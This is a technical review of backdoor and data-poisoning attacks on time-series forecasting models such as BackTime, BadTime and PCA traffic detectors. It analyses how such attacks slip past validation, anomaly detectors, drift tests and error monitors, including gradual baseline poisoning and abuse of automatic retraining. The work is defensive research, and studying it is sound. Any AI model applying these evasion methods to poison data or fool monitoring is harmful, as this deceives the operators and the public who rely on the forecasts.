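A rolling backtest trains a model on everything up to some date, scores it on the next stretch, then moves the date forward and repeats, so each period is used first for validation and then for training. If an attacker tampers with a feed from March to May and the backtest retrains at the start of each month, the model scored on March has trained only on clean data. It hasn't learned to respond to the trigger and may forecast the altered stretches badly. The model scored on April has trained on the poisoned March data and may forecast the attacker's target patterns correctly. The tampering has stopped by June, so a backdoored model scored on that month forecasts clean data about as well as usual.

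The backtest could thus show a bump in March that fades once the model retrains. Roadworks that change traffic patterns in March would produce the same curve, and the team would probably conclude that its retraining schedule works. The bump may not appear at all, because the values BackTime inserts could be easier to forecast than the traffic they replace. BackTime overwrites the moments that a clean model forecasts worst, and its replacement values stay close to the last genuine reading. If the poison is only in training data from before the first scored month, every model in the backtest carries the backdoor, but every score measures error on clean data.

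Cross-validation divides the record into blocks and holds out each one in turn while a model trains on the rest. If all the poison is in one block, only the model trained without that block is clean, and it is scored on the poison. The other models are backdoored but scored on clean data. A high error on the poisoned block might attract attention, but a block with a holiday or a snowstorm would stand out too. If the poison is spread throughout the record, as in BackTime's experiments, every model is backdoored and every held-out block contains target patterns that improve the model's score. Assigning individual windows to blocks at random makes the poison even harder to detect, because overlapping windows from the same injection then end up in both the training and held-out data.

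Many training programs also use the validation score for early stopping. They check the score after each pass through the data, stop when it no longer improves, and keep the version of the model that scored best. With a clean validation period, early stopping could in principle weaken a backdoor if the model learned the ordinary patterns before the hidden response. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Xiang and colleagues report testing this, and a response that appears in a fifth of the training windows may not develop late. If the validation period contains the attack, learning the backdoor improves the score, so early stopping would tend to prolong training and save a version with a strong backdoor.

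Before replacing a model in service, a careful team compares the new version with the old one on the same recent data. This check is the most likely to show the 6% rise, provided that the old model and the recent data are clean and the two models are otherwise alike. In practice they differ, because the new model has trained on more history and from a different random start. A backdoored model can also score better than a clean one, as it did on Weather and ETTm1. There it would have replaced the clean model, and the next comparison would have been between two backdoored models.

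### Poisoning that does lower accuracy

Validation is a much better check on an attacker who wants to make all forecasts worse. Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, studied this threat for electricity companies, which forecast demand ("load") from past consumption. They took public data from a 2012 forecasting competition, multiplied values in the load history by random factors, and trained four kinds of model to forecast a year ahead. Support vector regression, which largely ignores small errors when it fits a curve, was the most robust, followed closely by multiple linear regression, then a neural network, and last a fuzzy regression model. As the attack grew larger, all four stopped giving satisfactory forecasts.

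A holdout of true consumption data would show such a failure. A holdout with the same kind of tampering might too, because no model can predict random multipliers and the error would stay high. But if someone systematically raises every reading in the archive by 20%, a model can learn the inflated series and get a normal score relative to the series' level. The error would then be visible only in a comparison with a separate record, such as customers' bills.

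Two other early papers have "poisoning" in their title or abstract but describe evasion. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, altered the recent values fed into a fixed model that computes each forecast as a weighted sum of the last few values. In one example, they shifted forecasts of US natural gas prices by slightly changing the five most recent prices. Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Boundaries*, similarly altered the inputs to a neural network that forecasts mobile network traffic. Their best defence detects altered inputs and cleans them before forecasting, and it retained about 92% of the original model's accuracy on clean data. A validation score computed before either attack can't reveal it.

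In *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019) changed the historical data, using synthetic series of 100 values. They aimed to make a model that forecasts from a weighted sum of the last seven values learn weights closer to a set the attacker had chosen. With a larger budget for changes, the learned weights came closer to the target. Their claim that even the smallest budget moved the model a long way is unreliable, because they subtract a loss, defined as half a squared distance, from a plain distance. They report only how close the weights came to the target, not forecasting error, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether validation would reveal the attack.

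A backdoor is hard to hide in a linear model like the one in Alfeld and colleagues' 2016 paper. In the paper's example, Wednesday's forecast is 0.5 times Tuesday's value minus 0.6 times Monday's. Raising Tuesday's value by 0.2 therefore raises the forecast by 0.1, whatever Monday's value is, and an attacker cannot limit that effect to one rare pattern. To get a large effect from a small trigger, the attacker would have to make the weights large, which would also cause errors in ordinary forecasts that a clean holdout would reveal.

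### Changes that could help

Taking the holdout from an independent source that the attacker couldn't reach, such as a second set of road counters or raw detector logs, would catch general loss of accuracy and stop poisoned validation data from rewarding the backdoor. It would not expose the backdoor, however. Lin and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues measured clean errors on inputs without triggers, which is what an independent holdout would supply, and found the small and inconsistent changes described above. An independent record is more useful for comparing readings one by one with the archive over the same dates.

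A team could also train a simple benchmark, such as a weighted-sum model, on whatever trusted data it has, since this needs far less history than a neural network. The benchmark will usually be less accurate, so comparing average errors would not reveal a 6% rise in the network's error. It would be more promising to find individual windows where the two models' forecasts differ sharply and check whether similar inputs precede them. If the archive still contains the injections, a backdoored network should forecast the target pattern after each trigger, and the simple model should not. The forecasts would also differ in unusual situations that the network forecasts better, and these might account for most of the disagreements. None of the attack papers tests this comparison, so how well it would work against BackTime is unknown.

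Reporting error by channel avoids the dilution in the overall average. BackTime poisons 30% of channels. If those channels accounted for the entire 0.96 increase in average error on PEMS03, their own error would rise by about 3.2 vehicles, or 18%, which is easier to notice. Lin and colleagues do not publish errors by channel, so it isn't known whether the damage is concentrated or spread across the network. The check also requires a clean holdout, because the estimate above suggests that a poisoned one could make the attacked channels look better than they should.

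Besides the mean absolute error, Lin and colleagues report the root mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight and so partly tests worst-case errors. For TimesNet on PEMS03, it rose by 3%, 2% and 1% with the three target patterns, at most about half the percentage rise in mean absolute error. The extra error on clean inputs therefore seems to come mostly from slightly worse forecasts, with few large failures for a worst-case report to find. A list of the worst individual windows might still reveal a problem, but the paper doesn't include one.

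Retraining the model without certain blocks of history is the most demanding of these changes. It makes sense when tampering is concentrated in time, for instance if someone controlled a feed for six weeks. A model trained without those weeks would have no backdoor, and its forecasts for the archived windows from that period would differ from the full model's wherever the trigger occurs. The average score on clean data would still barely change, so the team would again have to compare forecasts window by window. Leaving out a block does little against poison spread over the whole record. Removing half of the 55 training days in PEMS03 would remove about half of the injections, but the remaining days would still be poisoned at 3%. Neither attack paper reports retraining with blocks left out.

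## Would anomaly detection find the altered timestamps?

An anomaly detector scores each reading or timestamp by how poorly it fits the rest of the record, and an analyst reviews those that score above a threshold. The detector examines the data rather than a model's forecasts, so a team can run it on an archive before training anything. Whether it would expose a backdoor depends on what it measures and how much the attacker's edits change that measurement.

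### Four ways to score a reading

In the earlier example, the road sensor's last genuine count is 200. BackTime keeps its 11 false readings between 160 and 240 while real traffic climbs to 350.

The simplest detectors are range rules, which flag counts that are negative or above the road's capacity, and rate-of-change rules, which flag counts too far from the previous reading. All 11 false readings are ordinary counts, so a range rule would not flag them. Attackers can also design triggers to avoid both rules. In optimizing BadTime's trigger, Xiang and colleagues penalize values outside the channel's recorded minimum and maximum, as well as large jumps between readings. BackTime does leave one possible trace when the target pattern ends and the record returns to real traffic, which here means a jump from about 200 to 350 in five minutes. A rate-of-change rule could flag that jump, but genuine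 counts jump too, and none of the attack papers reports how visible the jumps left by an attack are.

Other detectors predict each reading from earlier ones and score the forecast residual, which is the gap between the prediction and the recorded value. If the recorded value is 200, a forecast made an hour ahead might be 350, leaving a gap of 150. But a detector that predicts only one step ahead uses the latest readings, which by then are false, so it predicts roughly 200 and the gap is small. BackTime also targets timestamps that a clean model forecasts badly, where genuine readings would leave large gaps too.

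Detectors based on reconstruction error use a neural network that compresses a stretch of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. After training on normal data, the network rebuilds familiar shapes well and unfamiliar ones badly. A small wobble followed by a gentle hump is probably easy to rebuild, so it would get a low anomaly score.

The last kind looks for channels that depart from their usual relation to one another. If neighbouring sensors normally rise together and one stays near 200 while the others climb to 350, the mismatch is suspicious even though 200 is a normal count. This seems the most promising approach against BackTime, which alters only 30% of channels. It would work less well if the attacker altered a whole cluster of neighbouring sensors.

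### GDN and USAD on a poisoned archive

Lin and colleagues tested BackTime against two neural detectors, USAD (2020) and GDN (2021). USAD measures reconstruction error with two networks that share a compression stage. The first is trained to reconstruct windows that the second cannot distinguish from real ones, and the second is trained to distinguish them. This training amplifies small reconstruction errors. A window's score is a weighted sum of the error after the first network and the error after both in sequence.

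GDN combines forecast residuals with relations between channels. It learns which channels behave alike, links each one to those most similar to it, and forecasts its next reading from the recent readings of the linked channels. It then scores each timestamp by the channel that departs furthest from its forecast, relative to that channel's usual errors:

score = max over channels of (|error| − median error) / interquartile range of errors

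Lin and colleagues trained both detectors on the clean test period, then used them to score the poisoned training period. They report AUROC and the F1 score. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen altered timestamp scores higher than a randomly chosen unaltered one. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged timestamps that are altered) and recall (the share of altered timestamps that are flagged) at a particular threshold.

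| Dataset | GDN AUROC | GDN F1 | USAD AUROC | USAD F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 | 0.545 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.000 |
| PEMS04 | 0.527 | 0.497 | 0.518 | 0.000 |
| PEMS08 | 0.533 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.067 |
| Weather | 0.645 | 0.602 | 0.539 | 0.000 |
| ETTm1 | 0.537 | 0.497 | 0.528 | 0.000 |

On PEMS03, GDN ranks the altered timestamp above the unaltered one 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GDN did better than USAD on all five datasets, which fits the idea that relations between channels are the most useful clue. Its score of 0.645 on Weather is harder to explain. Weather has only 21 channels, and scoring by the worst channel may hide a small edit when there are hundreds of sensors, because one of them nearly always has an unusual reading. But GDN scored only 0.537 on ETTm1, which has just seven channels.

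Lin and colleagues interpret F1 scores near 0.5 or 0 as close to random guessing. However, the F1 score of a guess depends on how much of the record is altered. If a detector flags every timestamp and a share p is altered, its recall is 1, its precision is p, and

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every timestamp gives an F1 score of 0.06 if 3% of timestamps are altered and 0.496 if 33% are. GDN scored between 0.497 and 0.501 on four of the datasets, probably because it flagged almost everything and about a third of timestamps counted as altered, the upper limit calculated earlier for injections that don't overlap. Averaging F1 over altered and unaltered timestamps could also give about 0.5, but USAD's score of 0 makes that unlikely. The explanation is still an inference, because Lin and colleagues publish neither the threshold nor the altered share. If it is right, BackTime evaded these detectors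 even though it altered about a third of the timestamps in the poisoned channels.

USAD scored zero on four datasets because it flagged none of the altered timestamps at the chosen threshold. Its threshold was probably too high, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was about the same as chance.

### What an analyst would have to review

Suppose a team sets the threshold so that 5% of unaltered timestamps raise an alarm. If the scores of altered and unaltered timestamps follow bell curves of equal width, GDN's AUROC on PEMS03 corresponds to catching about 7% of the altered ones. The table compares this with a strong detector that catches 86%, as GDN did with much larger alterations in one of Xiang and colleagues' tests. It applies both detectors to PEMS03's training period, which has 15,725 timestamps, for a hypothetical attack with 20 injections and one with 470, BackTime's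 usual number, assuming the injections don't overlap.

| Attack and detector | Altered timestamps | Correct alarms | False alarms | Correct share of alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 injections, weak detector | 220 | 15 | 775 | 2% |
| 20 injections, strong detector | 220 | 189 | 775 | 20% |
| 470 injections, weak detector | 5,170 | 362 | 528 | 41% |
| 470 injections, strong detector | 5,170 | 4,446 | 528 | 89% |

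For the small attack, the weak detector raises 790 alarms, or about 14 for each day of the record, and only 15 are correct. Even with the strong detector, four out of five alarms are false, because unaltered timestamps outnumber altered ones by 70 to 1. These figures don't show whether 20 injections would be enough to plant a backdoor. The lowest rate Lin and colleagues tested corresponds to about 235 injections.

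With 470 injections, 41% of the weak detector's alarms are correct, but picking timestamps at random would be correct 33% of the time. The alarms therefore add little, and the analyst still cannot tell which are correct. Grouping readings doesn't help much either. If alarms were independent, the weak detector would raise at least one during 55% of injections and 43% of unaltered stretches of the same length. A drift test on the whole distribution might detect such a small difference over thousands of timestamps, but the difference is too small for judging individual readings.

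*Subtle Process Anomalies Detection Using Machine Learning Methods* (2024), an Idaho National Laboratory study of early signs of equipment failure at industrial plants, describes dropping two common methods, K-means clustering and isolation forests, because they raised too many false alarms. The team switched to a neural network with a memory of earlier readings, which gave eight days' warning of one failure. That result is encouraging for faults that develop over days, but a BackTime injection on traffic data lasts 55 minutes.

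### Would a different detector do better?

BackTime's test favoured the defender in one respect, because it trained the detectors on data known to be clean. A team that suspects its archive may have no such data. If it trains a detector on the poisoned archive, the detector will partly learn the attack as normal behaviour.

Some detectors need no clean reference. A common type compares each stretch of a series with all the others and flags the one whose closest match is least similar to it. This works for a single odd event, but it can miss hundreds of injections with the same target pattern because each has many close matches. A method that looks for repetition might still detect the attack, since Nguyen and colleagues found that poisoned windows were unusually alike.

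In other respects, the test put the detectors at a disadvantage. On PEMS03, they learned normal traffic from the last 18 days and then scored the first 55, so any seasonal change would have raised the anomaly scores of unaltered readings. Lin and colleagues also had no particular reason to make the detectors perform as well as possible. Both are general-purpose detectors that look for data that is hard to predict or reconstruct, but BackTime's nearly flat edits may be easier to predict than real traffic.

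A detector built for this attack could look for that lack of movement. Each BackTime injection on PEMS03 holds about 107 road sensors near their last genuine reading for 11 steps. This would be unremarkable at three in the morning, but as traffic builds later in the morning, it would be strange for a third of the sensors to level off at the same moment and start changing again together 55 minutes later. Counting how many channels go flat at times when they usually change would take little computation, but none of the three attack papers tests it. An attacker who used fewer channels or staggered the injections would be harder to catch this way.

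The attack papers don't test newer detectors either, such as models pretrained on large collections of unrelated series. Pretraining would help a team that has no clean data of its own to train a detector on. But the altered readings would still be hard to detect, because each is a plausible value at a plausible point in the series.

Scores on standard benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a detector would find altered timestamps. USAD's published F1 scores are calculated by counting a whole anomalous segment as detected if USAD flags any point in it, which can greatly overstate how well a detector finds individual timestamps. The benchmarks also contain events, such as attacks on the pumps and valves of a water-treatment plant, that generally disturb the readings far more than a backdoor needs to.

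### Retests by rival attackers

Liu and colleagues repeated the USAD test when they introduced TDBA, the attack with delayed target patterns. They also trained the detector on the clean test period and counted timestamps with injected triggers as anomalies. The two versions of TDBA had AUROCs between 0.495 and 0.531 on the three traffic datasets. BackTime had AUROCs of 0.528, 0.575 and 0.539, compared with 0.515, 0.518 and 0.498 in the original paper. All of these are close to chance, but two runs of nominally the same test differ by up to 0.06, so small differences in AUROC are weak evidence that one attack is stealthier than another.

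Xiang and colleagues ran a more informative test, measuring the share of altered data that each detector catches at a 5% false-alarm rate, where guessing would catch 5%. As a control, they shifted readings by three standard deviations at the positions of BadTime's trigger to check that the detectors could find a large change. The results for GDN, averaged over six forecasting models for the two attacks, were as follows.

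| Dataset | BackTime AUROC | BackTime caught | BadTime AUROC | BadTime caught | Control AUROC | Control caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.597 | 5% | 0.502 | 5% | 0.976 | 86% |
| ETTh2 | 0.801 | 6% | 0.543 | 5% | 0.999 | 100% |
| ETTm1 | 0.643 | 13% | 0.509 | 5% | 0.742 | 27% |
| ETTm2 | 0.641 | 3% | 0.632 | 4% | 1.000 | 100% |
| Weather | 0.577 | 5% | 0.555 | 5% | 0.909 | 67% |
| Exchange | 0.585 | 0% | 0.514 | 6% | 0.940 | 4% |

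USAD was again weaker, with an AUROC from 0.43 to 0.70 for BackTime, from 0.44 to 0.58 for BadTime, and from 0.63 to 0.94 for the control. So the detectors do work on large changes like the shift in the control, which is 15 times BackTime's limit for a trigger value and 7.5 times its limit for a target value.

GDN caught only 6% of the altered data on ETTh2, although BackTime reports an AUROC of 0.80. The altered readings must rank above most of the unaltered ones but below the strangest 5%, so an analyst starting at the top of the list would see mainly unusual but unaltered readings. The same problem appears even in the control on Exchange, a dataset of currency rates, where the AUROC is 0.94 but the catch rate is 4%. A team choosing a detector should therefore ask for its catch rate at a false-alarm rate that the team's analysts can handle.

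The table's comparison of the two attacks is not entirely fair. Xiang and colleagues replaced BackTime's original seven-step target pattern with the one they had designed for BadTime, which lasts 52 steps by default. They also scored BackTime on a series poisoned by its injection procedure, but BadTime only on live inputs containing the trigger. BadTime leaves the stored archive unchanged, so its low scores apply only to screening live inputs.

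### Detectors for electricity load data

Power-system researchers have studied tampering with historical data for years, and they call it a data integrity attack. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, lists the usual templates: scaling, ramping, random changes, pulses and smooth curves. A scaling attack, for example, multiplies a stretch of load values by some factor. The attackers aim to make forecasts wrong in general, so the changes have to be large enough or last long enough to do damage.

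In *Descriptive Analytics-Based Anomaly Detection for Cybersecure Load Forecasting*, Yue, Hong and Wang (2019) present two methods to detect and repair long runs of tampered load values. They start from the premise that a coordinated attack can defeat ordinary outlier detection. One reason may be that when many neighbouring values are false, none of them stands out from the others. The second method found more of the tampering than the first, with fewer false alarms. A companion paper, *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection for Load Forecasting Under Cyberattacks*, reports "relatively high accuracy" on public load data and checks the method in thousands of simulated attacks. In *Cyber-resilient machine learning framework for accurate individual load forecasting and anomaly detection*, Tayseer, Talaat and colleagues tested detection on individual smart meters under scaling, ramping and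 random attacks.

These results probably don't apply to backdoors. A BackTime injection lasts 11 readings, which may be too few for a method designed for long runs to detect. The smooth-curve template most resembles a target pattern, but a backdoor also needs a trigger, which can be even smaller.

The trigger's changes are much smaller than the outliers used to test one detection method. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes a method that fits a regression and treats large departures from it as outliers. Its tests include load data with artificially raised values. With the settings in its simulations, the method does not flag departures of less than about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the noise, and the outliers in one of the main simulations are typically about 12 times that standard deviation. On PEMS03, the root mean squared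 error of Lin and colleagues' clean TimesNet model was about 34 vehicles. If that error stands in for the noise, the method would not flag departures below about 84 vehicles, and a typical simulated outlier would be about 410, while the trigger in the running example changes a count by at most 20.

The target pattern is easier to detect, since in the same example it leaves the recorded count about 150 vehicles below real traffic. Load forecasters often predict demand from the temperature, the hour and the day of the week, without using recent demand. A similar model for traffic would still forecast about 350 vehicles at that hour, because false readings just before it couldn't lower the forecast. Such models are usually less accurate, so their tolerance would have to be wider than 84 vehicles and could cover much of the gap.

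In *Ensuring Cyberattack-Resilient Load Forecasting with A Robust Statistical Method*, Jiao, Tang and colleagues accept that extreme outliers are easy to identify but warn that carefully designed attacks can escape detection and still do serious harm. They therefore propose a load forecasting model that tolerates corrupted inputs. The 2020 review describes a poisoning algorithm from 2019 that fooled load forecasting systems despite their anomaly detector.

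Genuine events can also look like attacks. *Cyber Risk Identification and Classification‐Based Load Forecasting Tool* (2025) gives the example of Delhi, where electricity demand changed during the pandemic in ways that could match several known attack patterns. The paper's forecasting method therefore takes government orders and the severity of the pandemic as inputs, so that data from outside the load record can account for a sudden fall in demand.

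## Can monitoring tell poisoning from ordinary distribution shift?

Operators usually monitor a deployed forecasting model by comparing recent inputs with a reference period and tracking the size of its errors. Unlike an anomaly detector that scores readings one by one, these checks pool thousands of readings, so they can detect a slight, persistent change that no single reading would reveal. Whether a backdoor causes such a change depends largely on how many readings the attacker alters. Traffic and electricity demand also change persistently for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

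### Comparing recent inputs with a reference

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares two samples from one channel. For any traffic count x, let F_ref(x) be the share of readings in the reference sample at or below x, and F_new(x) the same share in the new sample. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

If 40% of last month's readings were at or below 150 vehicles and 47% of this month's are, D is at least 0.07. With n independent readings in each sample, D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n) by chance one time in 20, so many teams set the alarm threshold there. For two samples of 10,000 readings, each covering about 35 days of five-minute counts, the threshold is about 0.019.

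Another common measure, the population stability index, sorts readings into bins and adds up how much each bin's share has changed. Maximum mean discrepancy, also common, compares how similar readings are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples. It can compare whole windows with several channels instead of single readings, so it can also detect changes in the order of readings or in how channels move together.

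If an attacker alters a fraction f of the new readings, the share of readings at or below a given x changes by at most f, because each altered reading can cross x only once. Altering 1% of 10,000 readings therefore moves the distribution function by at most 0.01, about half the threshold, and by that much only if every altered reading crosses the same value in the same direction. Random variation could still push D over the threshold, slightly more often than without the attack, but a team couldn't expect an alarm.

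The other measures have the same problem. If the reference fills ten equal bins and the attacker moves 1% of the readings from one bin to another, the population stability index is about 0.002, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.1 is stable. Maximum mean discrepancy is proportional to f, so replacing 1% of windows produces a hundredth of the discrepancy from replacing them all. A single live trigger affects even less data, only four readings per targeted channel. If the reference is a poisoned archive, it already contains similar triggers.

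BackTime can alter far more than 1% of the readings in each poisoned channel, up to about a third, so this limit no longer rules out an alarm. Whether a drift test raises one depends largely on how the altered readings change the distribution. BackTime keeps its values near the last genuine count, which makes them too low when traffic was about to climb and too high when it was about to fall. Over a month, many of these differences probably cancel out in the distribution. Lin and colleagues tested anomaly detectors, not drift tests, so the size of the remaining difference is unknown.

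The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test also ignores the order of readings. Reversing a whole day of traffic would leave D at zero, although it would change how past readings relate to future ones. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting cyberattacks in network traffic, describes the same problem with natural concept drift, which can make a model's decisions wrong without changing the observed distribution. A test on single readings is therefore poorly suited to finding a backdoor. Testing the changes from one reading to the next might work better against BackTime, because its nearly flat runs could produce too many small changes.

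### When readings are not independent

The 0.019 threshold is correct only if the readings are independent. Traffic counts taken five minutes apart are closely related, so 10,000 of them contain much less information than the same number of independent readings. If they contain only as much as 500 independent readings, the correct threshold is about 0.086. A monitor set to 0.019 would then raise an alarm almost every time, even without tampering. With the corrected threshold, an attacker could alter 8% of the readings without moving the distribution function far enough to cross it.

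Testing many channels produces more false alarms, even with a correct threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the 358 sensors of PEMS03 give about 18 false alarms per round of testing. If the readings were independent, a team would have to raise the threshold from 0.019 to about 0.031 to keep the chance of even one false alarm near 5%.

The team can reduce these false alarms by comparing Tuesday mornings only with other Tuesday mornings, and by setting the threshold from differences between past months instead of a formula that assumes independent readings. Matching by weekday and hour leaves less data, since one hour on one weekday supplies only 12 readings a week. If the past months already contained poison, some of the attacker's changes would pass as normal variation.

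### Tracking forecast errors

Error monitoring compares each forecast with the readings that follow. The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum of how far the errors exceed their average so far:

m_t = Σ (e_i − ē_i − δ), for i from 1 to t

alarm when m_t − min(m_1, …, m_t) > λ

Here e_i is the average error of forecast i across all channels, ē_i is the mean of the errors up to that point, δ is a small allowance and λ is the alarm level. While errors are normal, the allowance makes the sum drift downwards. If errors increase and stay high, the sum climbs from its lowest point until the rise exceeds λ. ADWIN, another common method, keeps a window of recent errors and tries different splits into an older and a newer part. When the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it discards the older part.

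Both methods respond mainly to lasting increases, and a backdoor produces brief ones. Nguyen and colleagues report a clean error of 17.6 vehicles for PEMS03 models backdoored with BackTime. Take 17 as the normal error, and suppose the trigger appears in one window in 1,000, or about once every three and a half days. It pushes the error in 30% of the channels to 100, measured against real traffic. The overall average then rises by

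(1/1,000) × 0.3 × (100 − 17) ≈ 0.025

This takes it from 17 to 17.025, an increase of 0.15%. A week of rain could easily change the average by more.

Page-Hinkley is more likely to detect the trigger than a long-run average, because it also reacts to short runs of large errors. In the triggered window, the average error across all channels is about 42, so its running sum jumps by nearly 25. With δ at 0.5, the sum takes about 50 ordinary windows, or four hours, to fall back. An alarm level of 20 would catch this jump. But if the forecasts for a two-hour rush period miss by five vehicles more than average, the sum rises by about 108, and the same alarm would go off on many ordinary days.

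A single use of the backdoor may also distort several forecasts in a row, because the trigger stays in the model's 12-step input after it first appears. If the effect fades evenly over seven forecasts as the target pattern runs out, the sum rises by about 96, which is still less than the rise in the rush-hour example. Adjusting for the usual error at each time of day would make the backdoor easier to detect, though an accident or a storm could still produce a similar rise.

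### Alarms for single channels and single forecasts

Reporting errors by channel removes only part of the dilution. In each attacked channel, the average error over 1,000 windows rises from 17 to 17.083, about 0.5%, because 999 of the windows are normal. The signal is much clearer to a monitor that checks individual errors, since about 107 sensors have errors six times their usual size at the same moment.

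An alarm on the worst error in any channel would register the attack but would also be noisy. PEMS03 has 358 sensors and 288 windows a day, so the team would check about 103,000 channel errors daily. If one in 1,000 crossed the alarm level for ordinary reasons, there would be about 100 alarms a day. Counting how many sensors have large errors at once would be more selective, because 107 is a lot of sensors to go wrong together. This count would not help against BadTime, which targeted only one channel in its main experiments.

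The larger problem is that monitoring may only be able to score a forecast after someone has acted on it. The first readings arrive after five minutes, but a forecast for the next hour can't be fully scored until the hour is over. By then, a traffic authority may already have changed its signal timings. At BadTime's longest horizon, 720 hourly steps, the last readings arrive 30 days after the forecast. Some backdoor defences instead inspect each live input for a trigger, which makes it possible to intervene before anyone uses the forecast.

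The recorded error may also be small when the attack succeeds. If a false forecast of a jam causes a real one, the forecast will look accurate. An attacker who still controls the sensors can also keep the recorded error small without causing a jam, by making them report the target pattern after the trigger. Error monitoring therefore needs an independent record, just as validation does.

### How ordinary shifts help an attacker

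Innocent changes, such as roadworks, can set off many drift alarms in a single month. After dozens of these alarms, staff reasonably expect the next one to be innocent too, so they may pay no more attention to an attacker's alteration. In *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations*, Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues (2025) point out that natural drift in satellite data can resemble poisoning.

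An alarm can also make the attack more effective if it automatically starts retraining. Such retraining is meant for real changes in the world, so it fits the model to the latest readings, including whatever caused the alarm. If the cause was tampering, the model learns from the tampered data. Discarding older data increases the effect, since two weeks of tampered readings make up about 4% of a year of training data but half of a four-week window.

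*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies a version of this problem. Security companies retrain malware classifiers on the files that differ most from the earlier training data, since the old classifier is most likely to be wrong about them. In the experiments, the attacker adds a trigger to harmless files and submits them. The files are labeled correctly, but the retrained classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. The attack succeeds if the classifier then labels malware with the trigger as harmless and the drift detector leaves it off the list of the most unusual files, usually the top 500, that analysts inspect.

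More poison did not always help the attacker. Some of the drift detectors compress each file and rebuild it, as USAD does with readings. As poisoned files accumulated, the part of the compressed representation used for typical harmless files became too crowded to keep files distinct. The retrained detector then moved files with the trigger further out, where they looked more unusual. The experiment doesn't measure how easily poison gets into the training data, because Yang and colleagues assume that every file added during retraining comes from the attacker. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test doesn't learn a compressed representation, so the crowding effect has no obvious counterpart there.

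Late feedback makes retraining riskier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), on systems that make risk decisions such as fraud detection, warns that poisoned data can enter a retraining batch before anyone finds the contamination, and that monitoring alone cannot prevent this. Delay matters less for traffic forecasters, who get their feedback within the hour, but waiting longer doesn't help if the readings are false.

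A team can reduce the risk by treating a drift alarm as a reason to inspect the new data before training on it. Zanotti's results on retail forecasts suggest that delaying retraining by a few weeks often does little harm. The inspection still needs evidence from outside the series, such as a roadworks calendar.

### Slow poisoning of the baseline

An attacker who acts over many weeks can also shift the baseline that the monitor treats as normal. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this in a detector for unusual traffic on an internet backbone. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most, to learn the few patterns in which traffic on the network's links usually rises and falls together. It then flags any measurement that doesn't fit these patterns. In the experiments, it relearned the patterns every week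 from the previous week's data, after removing everything it had flagged.

The attacker wants to flood a target with traffic later without raising an alarm. To prepare, they send junk traffic along the same route in amounts that vary over time, so the detector comes to treat large variations on that route as normal. In the gradual version, which the paper calls "Boiling Frog", the attacker adds a little more each week. Each new baseline includes the junk traffic that got through under the previous one, so the next increase looks less unusual.

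Rubinstein and colleagues measured the share of later flooding attacks that the detector missed.

| Preparation | Extra traffic on the attacked links | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 3.67% |
| One week, attacker can measure one link | 10% | 28% |
| One week, attacker knows all traffic, including future traffic | 10% | 38% |
| Three weeks, gradual | 5% growth per week | 50% |
| Three weeks, gradual | 15% growth per week | over 70% |

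The detector's own filter did little to stop the slow attack. With weekly growth of 1%, 2% or 5%, it rejected only about 5% of the junk traffic. At 15%, it rejected more at first, but the rejection rate fell to the same level after about a month. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), an earlier summary of the work by the same team, reports that giving the detector more patterns to learn did not protect it either.

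Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% after three weeks, and a one-week attack needs an increase of about 18% to get the same 50% miss rate. The final traffic levels are similar, so the main advantage of the gradual attack is that no single week has a large jump. The comparison is imperfect because the one-week results use real traffic from Abilene, a US research network, and the gradual results use synthetic traffic.

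Abilene's traffic changed so much over six months that the detector didn't work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues therefore generated synthetic weeks of traffic with no long-term drift, to give the detector an easy case, and it still failed. They argue that detection is harder when traffic drifts, because the detector can't distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. How quickly the gradual attack would work on drifting traffic remains untested.

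A drift monitor with a moving reference can miss poisoning that stays constant over time. Suppose every month of a traffic archive contains the same share of BackTime injections. A test that compares each month with the one before would find no change due to the attack, because both months are equally poisoned. Only the start of the poisoning could raise an alarm, and a gradual start would make that less likely.

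A fixed reference keeps the baseline from moving with the data. After ten weeks of 5% weekly growth, traffic is only 5% above the previous week but 63% above its original level. However, the difference from a fixed reference also includes every legitimate change since that period, so a team would have to keep accounting for the same new road or factory. The team would also need a reason to trust that the reference period itself was not poisoned.

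The defence in *Antidote* keeps the weekly updates but replaces the usual measure of spread with one based on medians, so that unusually large values have less influence on the baseline. It greatly reduced the effect of the poisoning in the team's tests. It would probably do less against BackTime, because the altered readings are mostly ordinary values, which a median-based method would not discount.

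Gradual or repeated poisoning doesn't always succeed. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tested a detector that monitors industrial equipment using reconstruction error and keeps training on new data. On recordings from SWaT, an experimental water-treatment plant, it resisted poisoning for all ten of the relevant attacks. The plant's physics may limit the attacker, because pumps, valves and water levels constrain one another and a forged reading has to fit with the rest. Road traffic has some similar constraints, since vehicles counted at one sensor tend to reach the next, but drivers can leave the road between them.

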